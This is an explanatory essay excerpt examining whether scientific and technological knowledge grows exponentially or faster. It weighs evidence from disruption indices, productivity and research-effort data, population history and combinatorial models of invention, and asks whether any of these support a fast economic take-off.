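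Even the smaller decline may not reflect a fall in disruption. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index falls automatically as scientists publish more. As the literature grows and reference lists lengthen, more papers cite at least one of any given paper's references, so R grows. In the example above, raising R from 10 to 50 cuts the index from 0.1 to 0.033, although the paper and its direct influence are the same. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their reanalysis of the data, which accounted for this effect, suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues answer that a version of the index without R also declines.

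Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, trace much of the decline for patents to a further problem, truncated data. The database starts in 1976, so a patent from 1980 appears to have few references because most of the patents it cites are too old to be included. According to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, restoring the older patents lowers the average score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09, and the score then falls only to 0.04 by 2005. This corrected fall is about a third of the 0.155 that Park and colleagues still find for patents between 1980 and 2010. The number of strongly disruptive patents rose over the long term.

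That last figure is the relevant one for the growth of knowledge. An average can fall because ordinary papers have become more numerous, even if the number of disruptive ones hasn't changed. The literature grew about 25-fold between 1945 and 2010, so the share of disruptive papers could have fallen to a twenty-fifth of its earlier level while their yearly number stayed the same. Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed nearly constant, which would mean that the total stock of them grew linearly. But every entry with missing references is counted as highly disruptive, so the data errors could distort this finding more than any other in their paper.

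### What the counts allow

Counts of important advances are compatible with both linear growth and slow exponential growth. On Huebner's fitted curve, the yearly number of events rose by a factor of 1.4 during the twentieth century. Linear growth would have kept that number constant, and exponential growth with a doubling time of 100 years would have doubled it. Counts of only the highest-quality advances are also compatible with logarithmic growth.

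Growth as fast as that of the literature is much harder to reconcile with Huebner's list. The number of papers per year rose more than 70-fold in the twentieth century. If important advances had kept pace, the list's editors would have had to miss about 98% of the discoveries of 2000 that met the standard they applied to 1900. Goetz might not find this absurd, since he thought there might be ten thousand unrecognised composers better than Mozart. A list of recognised advances can't show whether he is right.

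Exponential growth in advances is not enough to show synergy, because the number of people doing research also grew. Huebner's figures give a rough estimate of the feedback exponent φ, if population stands in for research effort and each person's output is proportional to k^φ, where k is the stock of knowledge. Between 1600 and 1873, the rate rose from about 7 to 16 events a year per billion people, while the stock implied by his exponential curve grew 6.7-fold. That gives a φ of about 0.4, or about 0.9 if the stock also includes the 1,385 earlier events. After 1873, the rate fell back to 7 while the stock more than doubled, which gives a φ of about −1 whether or not the earlier events are included.

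Even the estimates for the earlier period are probably too high. The number of scientists grew faster than the population, so some of the rise in advances per head came from a larger share of people doing science. These counts give no evidence of an exponent of 1. Even if the exponential growth with a doubling time of 100 years really did come from synergy, important advances would take about 1,000 years to grow a thousandfold.

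## Knowledge measured by productivity, with people and money in the loop

Economists rarely count discoveries. They measure knowledge by how much it helps people produce. If a factory has the same workers and machines as last year but makes 5% more goods, its productivity has risen by 5%. For a whole economy, the usual equation is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, and α is a constant of about 0.3. A is total factor productivity. Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour, so they calculate A as whatever remains. If capital and labour both rise by 10% and output rises by 12%, A has risen by about 1.8%.

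This measure doesn't depend on a historian's list, and it weights each idea by its use. But A also reflects everything else that affects output, such as regulation and bad harvests. It often falls in a recession, although no knowledge has been lost. In the equations that follow, A replaces k.

### Romer's model and Jones's objection

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model of growth in which

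dA/dt = δHA

Here H is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. This is synergy with people included, because the growth constant a is now δH. A fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Romer knew that a larger stock of ideas might instead make discovery harder, but he saw no evidence of this in recent history, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*.

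In 1995 Charles Jones objected to Romer's equation because the number of researchers had multiplied while growth had not. Scott Alexander estimates the size of the discrepancy in his Slate Star Codex post *Is Science Slowing Down?*. The American economy grew by about 2% a year in 1930 and has about 25 times as many researchers now, so Romer's equation predicts that it should be growing by about 50% a year. That is well above the 30% that economists call explosive, so if the equation were right, ordinary hiring would already have caused a take-off by that standard.

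Jones's alternative lets both inputs have diminishing returns:

dA/dt = δH^λ A^φ

The feedback exponent is φ. The exponent λ is the return to effort, which is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, a field needs four times as many people to double its output.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δH^λ A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, the rate falls as A rises unless H^λ grows fast enough to make up for it. Growth can be steady only when the two balance, which happens at

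growth rate of A = λn / (1−φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and n = 1% a year, productivity grows by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate falls towards zero, although A itself keeps rising. A government that doubles the number of researchers once gets faster growth for a while and a permanently higher level of A, but the growth rate later returns to where it was.

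Setting φ = 0 in this formula gives the imaginary field of 400 researchers described earlier, whose results grew by 4% a year without help from past results.

### Bloom and colleagues' estimates

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same pattern in particular products and firms as well as in the whole American economy. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the "effective" number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. This measure includes spending on laboratory equipment as if it were extra staff, without treating a pay rise as extra research effort.

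Research productivity across the whole economy has fallen by about 5% a year since 1930, which halves it every 14 years. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The wage series could mislead, because a larger share of people now go to college and the average graduate may be less able than before. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) repeats the calculations with two other wage series, and research productivity in the whole economy still falls by 4.1% or 4.4% a year. The article's summary says that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", which is slightly too strong, because research productivity for cotton rose by more than 2% a year on one of the two measures of research.

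Bloom and colleagues calculate β, the percentage by which research productivity falls when A rises by 1%. In the notation used here, with λ set to 1, the feedback exponent φ is 1 − β. Research productivity fell by 4.1% a year while economy-wide productivity grew by about 1.6%, so β is about 2.5 and φ is about −1.5. The article's original wage series gives a β of about 3 and a φ of about −2.

For Moore's law β is only 0.2, so φ is 0.8. β is low even though research productivity fell faster for transistors than for the whole economy, because transistor density grew by about 35% a year, so each 1% of progress reduced research productivity only slightly. An exponent of 0.8 still falls well short of synergy over several decades. The equation implies that density would have grown roughly 600-fold by 2014 if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. It actually grew about 400,000-fold.

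The estimates also depend on setting λ to 1. Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira pooled published estimates in 2018 and 2020, and found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas but fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort (a λ below 1). If λ is 0.2, the history that gave a φ of −1.5 gives a φ of 0.5. Much of the apparent difficulty of finding ideas would then come from researchers getting in each other's way. Aggregate data cannot separate this explanation from ideas themselves becoming harder to find.

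### Percentages and amounts

Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, compares a percentage growth rate with the absolute number of researchers. Alexander asks whether this is fair, since the number of transistors on a chip and the number of researchers working on them both grew exponentially. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises the same doubt about using this comparison as the benchmark.

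The choice of measure matters a great deal for transistors. Between 1971 and 2014, annual output per researcher fell by a factor of about 18 when measured as percentage growth in transistors per chip, but rose more than 20,000-fold when measured as the number of transistors added to a chip.

Michael Webb, who co-wrote the paper, answered the objection at a conference that Alexander attended. If someone discovers a material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension, a manufacturer can fit about 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip had a hundred before or a million. If discoveries generally work like this, it is natural to measure each one as a percentage improvement.

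This is a good defence of the percentage, but it undermines φ = 0.8 as a measure of how much knowledge helps produce more knowledge. If each discovery adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, the stock of discoveries is the logarithm of that number. The logarithm grew linearly while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. If we count from a chip with one transistor and take 2,300 transistors as the figure for 1971, the exponent for the stock of discoveries is about −3, for the same chips that gave 0.8.

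For the economy as a whole, the unit matters much less. Research productivity measured in percentages and in absolute amounts can diverge only by as much as A grows, and A grew about fourfold between 1930 and 2015. Over that period, research productivity fell by 4.1% a year in percentage terms, which compounds to a factor of 30 or more, and it still fell about eightfold in absolute terms.

New drugs can be counted directly, which avoids percentages. Bloom and colleagues counted the new compounds that the American drug regulator approved each year. Research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. The number of new drugs per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, so the fall over the whole period was fivefold. The count ignores how much good each drug does, but because it doesn't use percentages, the choice of unit can't explain the decline.

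Alexander accepts the decline and disputes only that it needs a special explanation. He thinks steady progress from exponentially growing effort should be the default expectation in any field. His example is psychology, where a handful of founders may have made ten discoveries worth a textbook page each, but nobody expects today's hundred thousand psychologists to make a hundred thousand such discoveries. Like any count of recognised advances, this one depends on what editors choose to include. The argument is stronger for quantities like life expectancy, which editors don't control.

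### Growth by constant additions

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) questions whether productivity has grown exponentially. If American productivity is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since, or 2.45% of its 1947 level. After about 40 years it had doubled, so the same addition was about 1.2% of the new level. Philippon sees this linear growth as the explanation for a slowdown that puzzled economists who expected a constant percentage.

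He tested this by fitting both patterns to data for 1947 to 1983 and using each to predict 1984 to 2019. Both fitted the earlier data about equally well, but the straight line's predictions came close while the exponential's were too high.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) formally compared exponential and additive models of growth, using American data from 1890 to 2022. They began with a 90% probability on exponential growth and updated it according to how well each model predicted productivity ten years ahead. By the end of the sample, nearly all the probability had moved to additive growth. The additive model's average squared error was less than half the exponential model's. It also predicted better in 22 of 23 countries.

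Additions to A would be constant if φ were 0 and research effort never changed, and the three economists suggest that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole. But Fort and colleagues find that American firms' research spending has roughly tripled since 1977, after inflation. On Philippon's line, A rose only about 1.6-fold in the 40 years after 1977. If tripled effort gave the same yearly addition, and λ is 1, φ has to be about −2.5. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon themselves say that their result doesn't solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

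Additive growth rules out synergy within the last 90 years, but the yearly addition to productivity has jumped in the past. Philippon finds that it became larger somewhere between 1650 and 1700, again around 1830, and again around 1930, when it more than tripled. He links the jumps to technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity. Knowledge might therefore still speed up its own growth through rare inventions that make every later yearly addition larger, and a straight line fitted between two jumps would not show this.

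Output per worker also grows faster than productivity, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to install more machines. Even if productivity (A) rises by the same amount each year, output per hour and incomes rise by more each year than the last, although by a shrinking percentage.

### Patents in place of productivity

Fort and colleagues object to a different step, in which Bloom and colleagues infer how many ideas researchers find from how fast output grows. This inference is safe only if the link between ideas and output never changes. Fort and colleagues used confidential census records to follow American firms from 1977 to 2021, and measured the link from research to patents separately from the link from patents to growth.

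Patents per dollar of research rose. The decline that earlier economists had found also appears in the data for companies listed on the stock market, but it disappears when all firms are included. Even among listed companies, each dollar of research came to produce more patents that later inventors cited, and more of the "breakthrough" patents that Kelly and his co-authors identified from the patents' wording.

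The return to extra research spending within a firm also improved. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research budget by 10% obtained about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, it obtained about 4.8% more. Doubling the budget would have brought about 20% more patents in the first period and 39% more in the second, both far below proportional returns. These figures are correlations and may not measure the effect of spending itself, since firms may raise their budgets when they already expect good results.

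Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also increased their sales per worker faster, and this relationship did not weaken. Growth unrelated to a firm's own patents did decline. Fort and colleagues estimate that the sales of patenting firms grew by about 70% over 40 years, and patents predicted about 19 percentage points of that growth. After 2007, factors other than patents reduced growth. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

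The study makes a negative φ harder to infer from output alone. If patents are a fair count of ideas, and each research dollar yields more of them as the stock of ideas grows, then φ is above zero. The weak point is the link from patents to growth, because a firm with a new patent can grow by taking customers from a rival, which raises its sales by more than it raises the economy's output. Patents could therefore still predict which firms grow even if the average patent added less and less to overall productivity.

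Synergy would require much more than a positive φ. In Romer's equation, where φ = 1 and λ = 1, tripling research spending should triple the growth rate of the stock of patents. Fort and colleagues report that this growth rate rose, with large swings over the last century, but the returns they estimate within firms are too far below proportional to support Romer's equation.

### The loop through output

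Up to this point research effort has come from outside the model. Suppose instead that research effort R is a fixed share s of output, and that output rises as a power of productivity, A^σ. Then

R = sA^σ

and putting this into dA/dt = δR^λ A^φ gives

dA/dt = δs^λ A^(φ+λσ)

This is the earlier power law with φ + λσ in place of φ, so growth is exponential when the sum is 1 and hyperbolic when it is above 1. Science could take off even if each discovery made the next one harder, as long as discoveries also paid for enough extra research.

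The size of σ depends on what research needs and on what people do with higher output:

- If the population is fixed and research takes people's time, σ is 0. Researchers' pay rises with everyone else's, so a fixed share of output always hires the same number of them.
- If the population is fixed but money can buy research directly, as equipment or materials, σ is about 1.4. It is above 1 because higher productivity also leads to more capital.
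- If extra output goes into feeding more people, σ can be much higher. Before the industrial revolution, most people lived near subsistence and land was limited. If doubling the workforce raised output by only about 59% (the power two-thirds), a doubling of A could support eight times as many people at the same income, so σ is 3.

In Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort grew by roughly 2.5% for every 1% rise in productivity over 85 years, while productivity growth stayed roughly steady or slowed. To keep growth steady without outside help, the loop has to raise research effort by the same 2.5% for each 1% rise in productivity, so the threshold for σ is about 2.5. The threshold is the same whether the diminishing returns come from a low φ or a low λ, as the table shows.

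| What happens to research effort | σ | φ + λσ, if φ = −1.5 and λ = 1 | φ + λσ, if φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed population, research needs people | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Slower than exponential |
| Fixed population, money buys research | 1.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 | Slower than exponential |
| Population rises with output | 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | Infinite at a finite date |

The middle row is generous because Bloom and colleagues measured effort in people. Effort measured in goods would have grown faster, which would push the threshold above 2.5. However, the pooled estimates of Neves and Sequeira are compatible with a φ above 0.5. With φ = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, the sum in the middle row is just over 1, but those values would have given productivity growth of about 4% a year since 1930, more than twice the actual rate.

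So the same returns to research can produce accelerating growth if technology increases the population, but slowing growth if it increases only income. The difference would shrink if money could buy a substitute for researchers, which is why economists' models of AI so often include a loop from income back to research.

### The two thresholds Goetz remembered

In the 2014 thread, Goetz recalled, without being sure, that theory gives two thresholds for the efficiency of science. Below the lower one, all future results add up to a finite total, while above the upper one, results grow exponentially.

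There is an upper threshold at φ + λσ = 1, but it depends on the exponent, not on efficiency in the ordinary sense. A more efficient scientific community, with a higher δ, moves along the same curve faster but cannot change the kind of curve.

In this family of equations, no value of φ + λσ is low enough to keep A below a fixed limit. Even if φ + λσ were −9, A would grow as time to the power 0.1. Each doubling would take about a thousand times as long as all the time before it, but A would eventually pass every level. The same is true whenever the rate of discovery is above zero at every level of knowledge, because getting from any level to the next then takes a finite time. Knowledge stays below a fixed limit only if returns reach zero at some level, because there is nothing left to find, or if effort shrinks.

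Shrinking effort gives a result close to what Goetz remembered. Suppose φ + λσ is 1.5 and λ is 1, but the workforce declines by 1% a year. Whether knowledge levels off then depends on how fast it is growing at the start:

- At 1% a year, the decline in people wins, and A levels off at four times its initial level.
- At exactly 2% a year, the two effects balance, and A grows exponentially at 2% forever.
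- At 3% a year, feedback wins, and the formula reaches infinity after about 110 years.

Here efficiency does decide the outcome, because a higher δ raises the starting growth rate. But there is only one threshold. Knowledge approaches a finite limit on one side of it, becomes infinite at a finite date on the other, and grows exponentially exactly at the threshold.

### Research spending as a share of output

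Along with his thresholds, Goetz wrote that spending on science had grown exponentially as a fraction of GDP until 1970, when it hit a ceiling. He argued that spending could then grow only as fast as the economy, and that this limit should slow economic growth and so slow science further.

American official statistics support the idea that research spending stopped rising as a share of GDP, but not that it had reached a ceiling. Total spending on research and development, by business as well as government, rose from about 1.4% of GDP in 1953 to about 2.8% in 1964. It then fell to about 2.1% in the late 1970s and was back near its old peak by 2009. When Goetz wrote in 2014, the share was still no higher than it had been 50 years before, so it was reasonable to infer a ceiling. But the share passed 3% around 2019 and reached about 3.4% in 2022, and South Korea spends about 5%.

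His claim is better supported for public money. Federal research funding fell from almost 1.9% of GDP in 1964 to well under 1% in 2022, while business spending grew by more than enough to offset the decline. The overall share of GDP spent on research therefore now includes much less of the basic research Goetz was discussing and more product development.

A ceiling on the share would not cap effort either. The economy kept growing after 1964, and so did the effective number of researchers in Bloom and colleagues' data. Productivity growth in rich countries slowed in the 1970s, as Goetz's argument predicts, but if productivity follows Philippon's straight line, there was no slowdown to explain.

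Still, the share of output spent on research cannot rise forever. From 3.4%, fewer than five more doublings would take it to 100%. In Jones's model, a rising share can speed up growth only while it keeps rising, so some of the productivity growth of the last 70 years came from a source that will run out. After that, growth in the number of researchers has to come from population growth.

### Population and technology over the long run

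For most of history, knowledge reinforced its own growth by increasing the population. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and income per head stays near subsistence. In the simplest version, each person's contribution to knowledge is proportional to existing knowledge, which makes the growth rate of the population proportional to its size. Such growth is hyperbolic, so the model gives a reason for the curve that von Foerster's group had fitted in 1960.

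His estimates of world population, which go back a million years, show the growth rate rising with population until the 1960s, when it peaked at a little over 2% a year. By the early 2020s it had fallen below 1%. As people became richer they had fewer children, so extra output stopped leading to extra people. In terms of the table, σ dropped from about 3 to somewhere between 0 and 1.4, and the loop fell below its threshold.

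Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that could support the largest populations should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. The regions did rank in that order, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. But the comparison covers only a handful of regions, and they also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

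The economist Robin Hanson described the same history in 2000 as a series of exponentials, with the human economy doubling roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 or 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The growth rate is constant within each era, and the acceleration comes from two abrupt increases in that rate. Philippon's straight lines with jumps between them have a similar structure.

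In 2020, David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the hyperbola and fitted it to estimates of world output over the last 12,000 years. He found that output grew at a rate proportional to output raised to a power of about 1.55, close to the 1.5 that Bellina and colleagues assumed. His model's median date for infinite output was 2047. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts from the earlier data, as one would expect if the population part of the loop has broken.

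These models rest on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that most estimates of population before modern times are little better than guesses. Some scholars filled gaps by assuming smooth growth between a few uncertain points, so a smooth curve through their figures is weak evidence that growth was smooth. Without the early data, the record shows only slow growth of uncertain shape, followed by one large acceleration around the industrial revolution. Both a hyperbola and a single jump in the growth rate fit that pattern.

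Garfinkel's criticism weakens the case for a smooth law more than the case for the loop itself. Many local records support the claim that people near subsistence had more children when they had more food. It is uncertain whether larger populations produced ideas fast enough to cause the acceleration, or whether the industrial revolution had separate causes, such as cheap coal or new institutions.

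### The industrial revolution as a take-off

The industrial revolution is the best candidate for a take-off without AI. By Hanson's figures, it made the economy double about 60 times as often as before. That is a larger speed-up than the tenfold jump, from 3% to 30% a year, that economists would call explosive growth today.

It was not a fast take-off by any of the three tests. World output never grew by 30% in a year. Goetz's definition allows six months, but even the change from the old pace of growth to the new one took more than a century. On Bostrom's scale it was at most a slow take-off, because world output has grown only about a hundredfold since 1820, well short of the thousandfold rise used here for "vastly greater".

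## Why discoveries could make further discovery easier or harder

The feedback exponent φ describes how the effort needed for each discovery changes as knowledge grows. If that effort halves whenever the stock of knowledge doubles, φ is 1. If it stays the same, φ is 0, and if it doubles, φ is −1. Growth records give a rough value for φ but don't show why it has that value. Earlier discoveries can reduce the effort by giving researchers better tools and more ideas to combine. They can also increase the effort, because the remaining problems are harder and there is more to learn.

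### New ideas from old ones

Feedback could be strong because many inventions combine things that already exist. The first aeroplane, for example, was a glider with an engine. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, or 1,013 combinations of two or more. Twenty ideas can form 190 pairs, about four times as many, or 1,048,555 combinations, about a thousand times as many. If a fixed share of untried pairs became discoveries each year, φ would be about 2. If a fixed share of all untried combinations did, knowledge would grow faster than any fixed value of φ allows.

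The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything that is one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula for how it grows (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible"):

Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)Mₜ + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i), summed over i = 2, 3, …, Mₜ

Mₜ is the number of ideas, tools or goods at step t. A fraction μ of them falls out of use at each step, and the first term counts the rest. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of Mₜ, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that yield something new during the step. The sum covers pairs, triples and so on, up to the combination of all Mₜ things.

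If every combination works and no ideas are lost, two ideas become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. With a low success rate, growth is slow at first. The table starts with ten ideas and assumes that one combination in 10,000 works at each step, however many ideas it combines, and that no ideas are lost.

| Step | Number of ideas |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 11.6 |
| 15 | 14.6 |
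| 16 | 17 |
| 17 | 30.5 |
| 18 | About 150,000 |
| 19 | A number with more than 45,000 digits |

A lower success rate lengthens the flat stretch but doesn't prevent the explosion. Cortês and colleagues find that with two initial ideas, the explosion takes about 85 steps if one combination in 100 works, and about 7,800 if one in 10,000 does. Losing ideas makes little difference unless the losses are large enough to wipe out the whole stock.

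In another version of the equation, single ideas can also improve without being combined. The stock of ideas then grows exponentially until combinations become the main source of growth. With 1% growth per step and a success rate of one in a million, the explosion comes at around step 210, and the exponential part of the curve shows no sign of it. So the long exponential growth of the scientific literature doesn't by itself rule out a later explosion.

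*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses the equation to explain the industrial revolution. In the model, people tinker with existing goods, alone or in combinations of up to four, and succeed at fixed rates. A take-off then needs no special cause, such as English institutions or Protestant beliefs. Rulers who seize inventions lower the success rate, but this only delays the take-off. If the model is right, the kind of reform Goetz wanted would change when a take-off happens but not whether it does.

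However, the model's fit to history is weak evidence, because Koppl and colleagues took population from historical estimates and chose the other parameters to match world output from AD 1 to 2015. With combinations of up to four goods, φ approaches 4 as the number of goods rises, so growth should keep accelerating. Yet growth in income per head has been fairly steady for a century.

The equation also leaves out the effort of trying combinations. In the table, the 30 ideas of step 17 form about 1.5 billion combinations, and people have to try all of them before step 18. Cortês and colleagues mention modelling a limited number of inventors as future work.

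The success rate is also odd, because people retry every combination at every step, and one that has already worked can count as new again. If they tried each combination only once, ten ideas would allow 1,013 trials. If each trial had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, there would be a 90% chance that they all failed and the process ended.

### Weitzman's limit on processing ideas

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* has a more realistic example, in which people try each pair of ideas only once. There are 100 ideas at the start, 1% of pairs work, and each test costs $1 million.

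| Round | Ideas | Untried pairs | Cost of trying them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The explosion depends on having enough ideas at the start. Each new idea forms a pair with every existing one, so if 1% of pairs produce a new idea, there must be about 100 existing ideas before each new idea leads to another. Ignoring luck and rounding, growth from 50 ideas stalls at about 90, but growth from 51 eventually explodes. This resembles the lower threshold Goetz remembered, below which all future results add up to a finite total.

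Cost becomes the limit in round 6. The tests in round 5 would cost less than a tenth of America's 2020 output of about $21 trillion, but those in round 6 would cost more than seven times that output.

Weitzman (1998) argues in *Recombinant Growth* that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to process ideas into usable form, because they can generate far more potentially useful ideas than they can process. Thomas Edison, for example, tried thousands of materials for the filament of the light bulb. While there are few possible combinations, researchers can afford to test them all, and growth accelerates. Once there are too many to test, the pace of discovery depends on the budget. If each test costs $1 million and 1% of tests succeed, $630 billion a year pays for 630,000 tests and yields 6,300 new ideas, whether 1.6 million pairs remain untested or 153 million. With a fixed budget,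 the number of new ideas per year therefore stays the same as knowledge grows, which means φ is 0.

Long-run growth in Weitzman's model is still exponential, because new ideas raise output and a fixed share of output funds research. In the notation used for the loop through output, λ is 1 because doubling the budget doubles the number of tests, and σ is 1 because output rises in proportion to ideas. The sum φ + λσ is therefore exactly 1. This partly addresses Solow's complaint about models that assume an exponent of 1, because Weitzman's model derives it from a constant cost per useful idea.

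In *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, Tsur and Zemel (2006) show that the cost per useful idea falls at first as more combinations of ideas become available, but only to a fixed floor. It falls because researchers can spread their money over more combinations and avoid the diminishing returns of spending heavily on each. People in the model also choose how much to spend on research. If an economy has too little capital, research may never be worthwhile, and the economy will then stagnate.

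Weitzman's result depends on the cost per test and the success rate staying constant. If combinations get harder to test as they become more complicated, growth can stop. If they get easier to test, output can become infinite in a finite time. The result also requires that money can buy more tests. If tests need researchers' time and the population is fixed, σ is 0.

Even under favourable assumptions, this kind of growth is too slow to be a fast take-off. The growth constant is proportional to the share of output that goes to research. Suppose it is 0.02 per year at the current American share of 3.4%. Spending all output on research, which is impossible because people need food, would raise the constant about 29-fold, to 0.59. Knowledge would then double every 14 months, far slower than the doubling every 18 days that a fast take-off requires.

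### The best of many recipes

In Weitzman's model, an idea is either useful or useless. But a light bulb is valuable mainly because it is better than a candle. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) therefore assigns each idea a level of quality and assumes people use only the best idea for each purpose.

He treats ideas as recipes. With N ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are K = 2^N possible recipes. Most are probably bad. The economist George Akerlof is said to have remarked that they are like "chicken ice cream". In the simplest version, the quality of each recipe is a random draw from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so the chance that a recipe is better than x is e^(−x). After K draws, the best quality so far, Z, is roughly the level that one recipe in K exceeds:

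e^(−Z) = 1/K, so Z = ln K

The best of 1,000 recipes has a quality of about 6.9, and the best of a million about 13.8, so finding one twice as good takes a thousand times as many recipes.

Substituting K = 2^N gives

Z = ln(2^N) = N ln 2 ≈ 0.69N

Going from ten ingredients to twenty raises the number of possible recipes from 1,024 to 1,048,576, but the quality of the best recipe only doubles, from about 6.9 to about 13.9. Better recipes become rare as quickly as the number of recipes grows, so the best one improves only in proportion to the number of ingredients. Its quality rises by about seven units a year if researchers add ten ingredients a year, and by 2% a year if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year.

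The growth of N therefore determines the growth of useful results. Jones models N with the same equation he used for productivity in 1995, with an exponent φ below 1. Long-run growth then depends on a rising number of researchers, as it did in the 1995 model, and the enormous number of combinations doesn't produce synergy.

The result also depends on how rare very good recipes are. The table shows the results for other distributions if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year.

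| Distribution of quality | Best of K recipes grows as | Growth of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto (very good recipes fairly common) | A power of K | Explosive |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln K) | Rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | ln K | 2% a year |
| Normal | √(ln K) | 1% a year |
| Gompertz (very good recipes extremely rare) | ln(ln K) | Constant additions |

Nobody knows which distribution describes the quality of real ideas. A normal distribution is plausible if a recipe's quality is the sum of many small effects, and a lognormal one if the effects multiply. The same rapid increase in combinations can therefore lead to steady growth or a take-off, depending on how ingredients interact.

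Another difficulty is that, in the simplest version of Jones's model, researchers spend the same total effort assessing the 1,024 recipes added by the eleventh ingredient as the 1,048,576 added by the twenty-first. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss unpromising combinations, such as chicken ice cream, at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. On average, each new ingredient produces about 0.7 recipes that beat the previous best, however large the cookbook is, so the number of ideas that deserve serious work stays manageable.

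This defence requires people to recognise bad combinations without trying them, which must get harder at some point. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. If a computer searched them one by one, making it a million times faster would let it handle only 20 more ingredients. The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl built a model in which the ability to search weakens as the number of possibilities grows. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that progress in this model slows but never stops.

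If every recipe costs something to test, as in Weitzman's model, the number of recipes tested grows exponentially when the research budget does. If recipe quality is exponentially distributed, the best recipe found then improves by the same amount each year. Philippon found this pattern in productivity, although other mechanisms could also produce it.

Jones tests his model against patent counts. An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum draws ideas from a Pareto distribution, so successful ideas are large improvements. A constant number of them each year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model each improvement is small, so the yearly number has to rise. American inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but they received 186,000 in 2019. The increase is evidence against a constant flow of ideas, but weaker evidence for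 Jones's model of combinations, because changes in patent law affect these counts as they did Huebner's.

Patents also provide more direct evidence that inventors combine existing technologies. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that found the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the nineteenth century to more than three-quarters in recent decades. Klein (2015), in *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress*, quotes another study of American patents, which found that the creation of new building blocks had slowed sharply while new combinations continued. If so, N has been growing slowly, and under Jones's model useful results should slow too. But Teng, in a paper on pharmaceuticals, describes the empirical evidence on combinatorial growth as thin.

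### Easy problems first

Combinations add to the supply of possible discoveries, but researchers also use up that supply. Cotton-Barratt considers a field whose problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about the same number of problems in each order of magnitude. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the number solved grows roughly as the logarithm of total effort.

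He uses an example of 100 equally valuable problems, the first of which takes one unit of effort and each later one 5% more than the one before. The hardest takes about 125 units. If researchers solve them in order, they make this much progress:

| Total effort | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 40 | 22 |
| 80 | 32 |
| 160 | 45 |
| 320 | 58 |
| 640 | 71 |
| 1,280 | 85 |
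| 2,560 | 99 |
| 5,120 | 100 |

In the middle of the table, each doubling of effort adds 13 or 14 solutions, as a logarithmic law predicts. At the start, the problems are almost equally easy, so doubling the effort nearly doubles the number of solutions. At the end, researchers run out of problems, so further effort adds no solutions. The law therefore underestimates returns in a new field and overestimates them in a nearly finished one.

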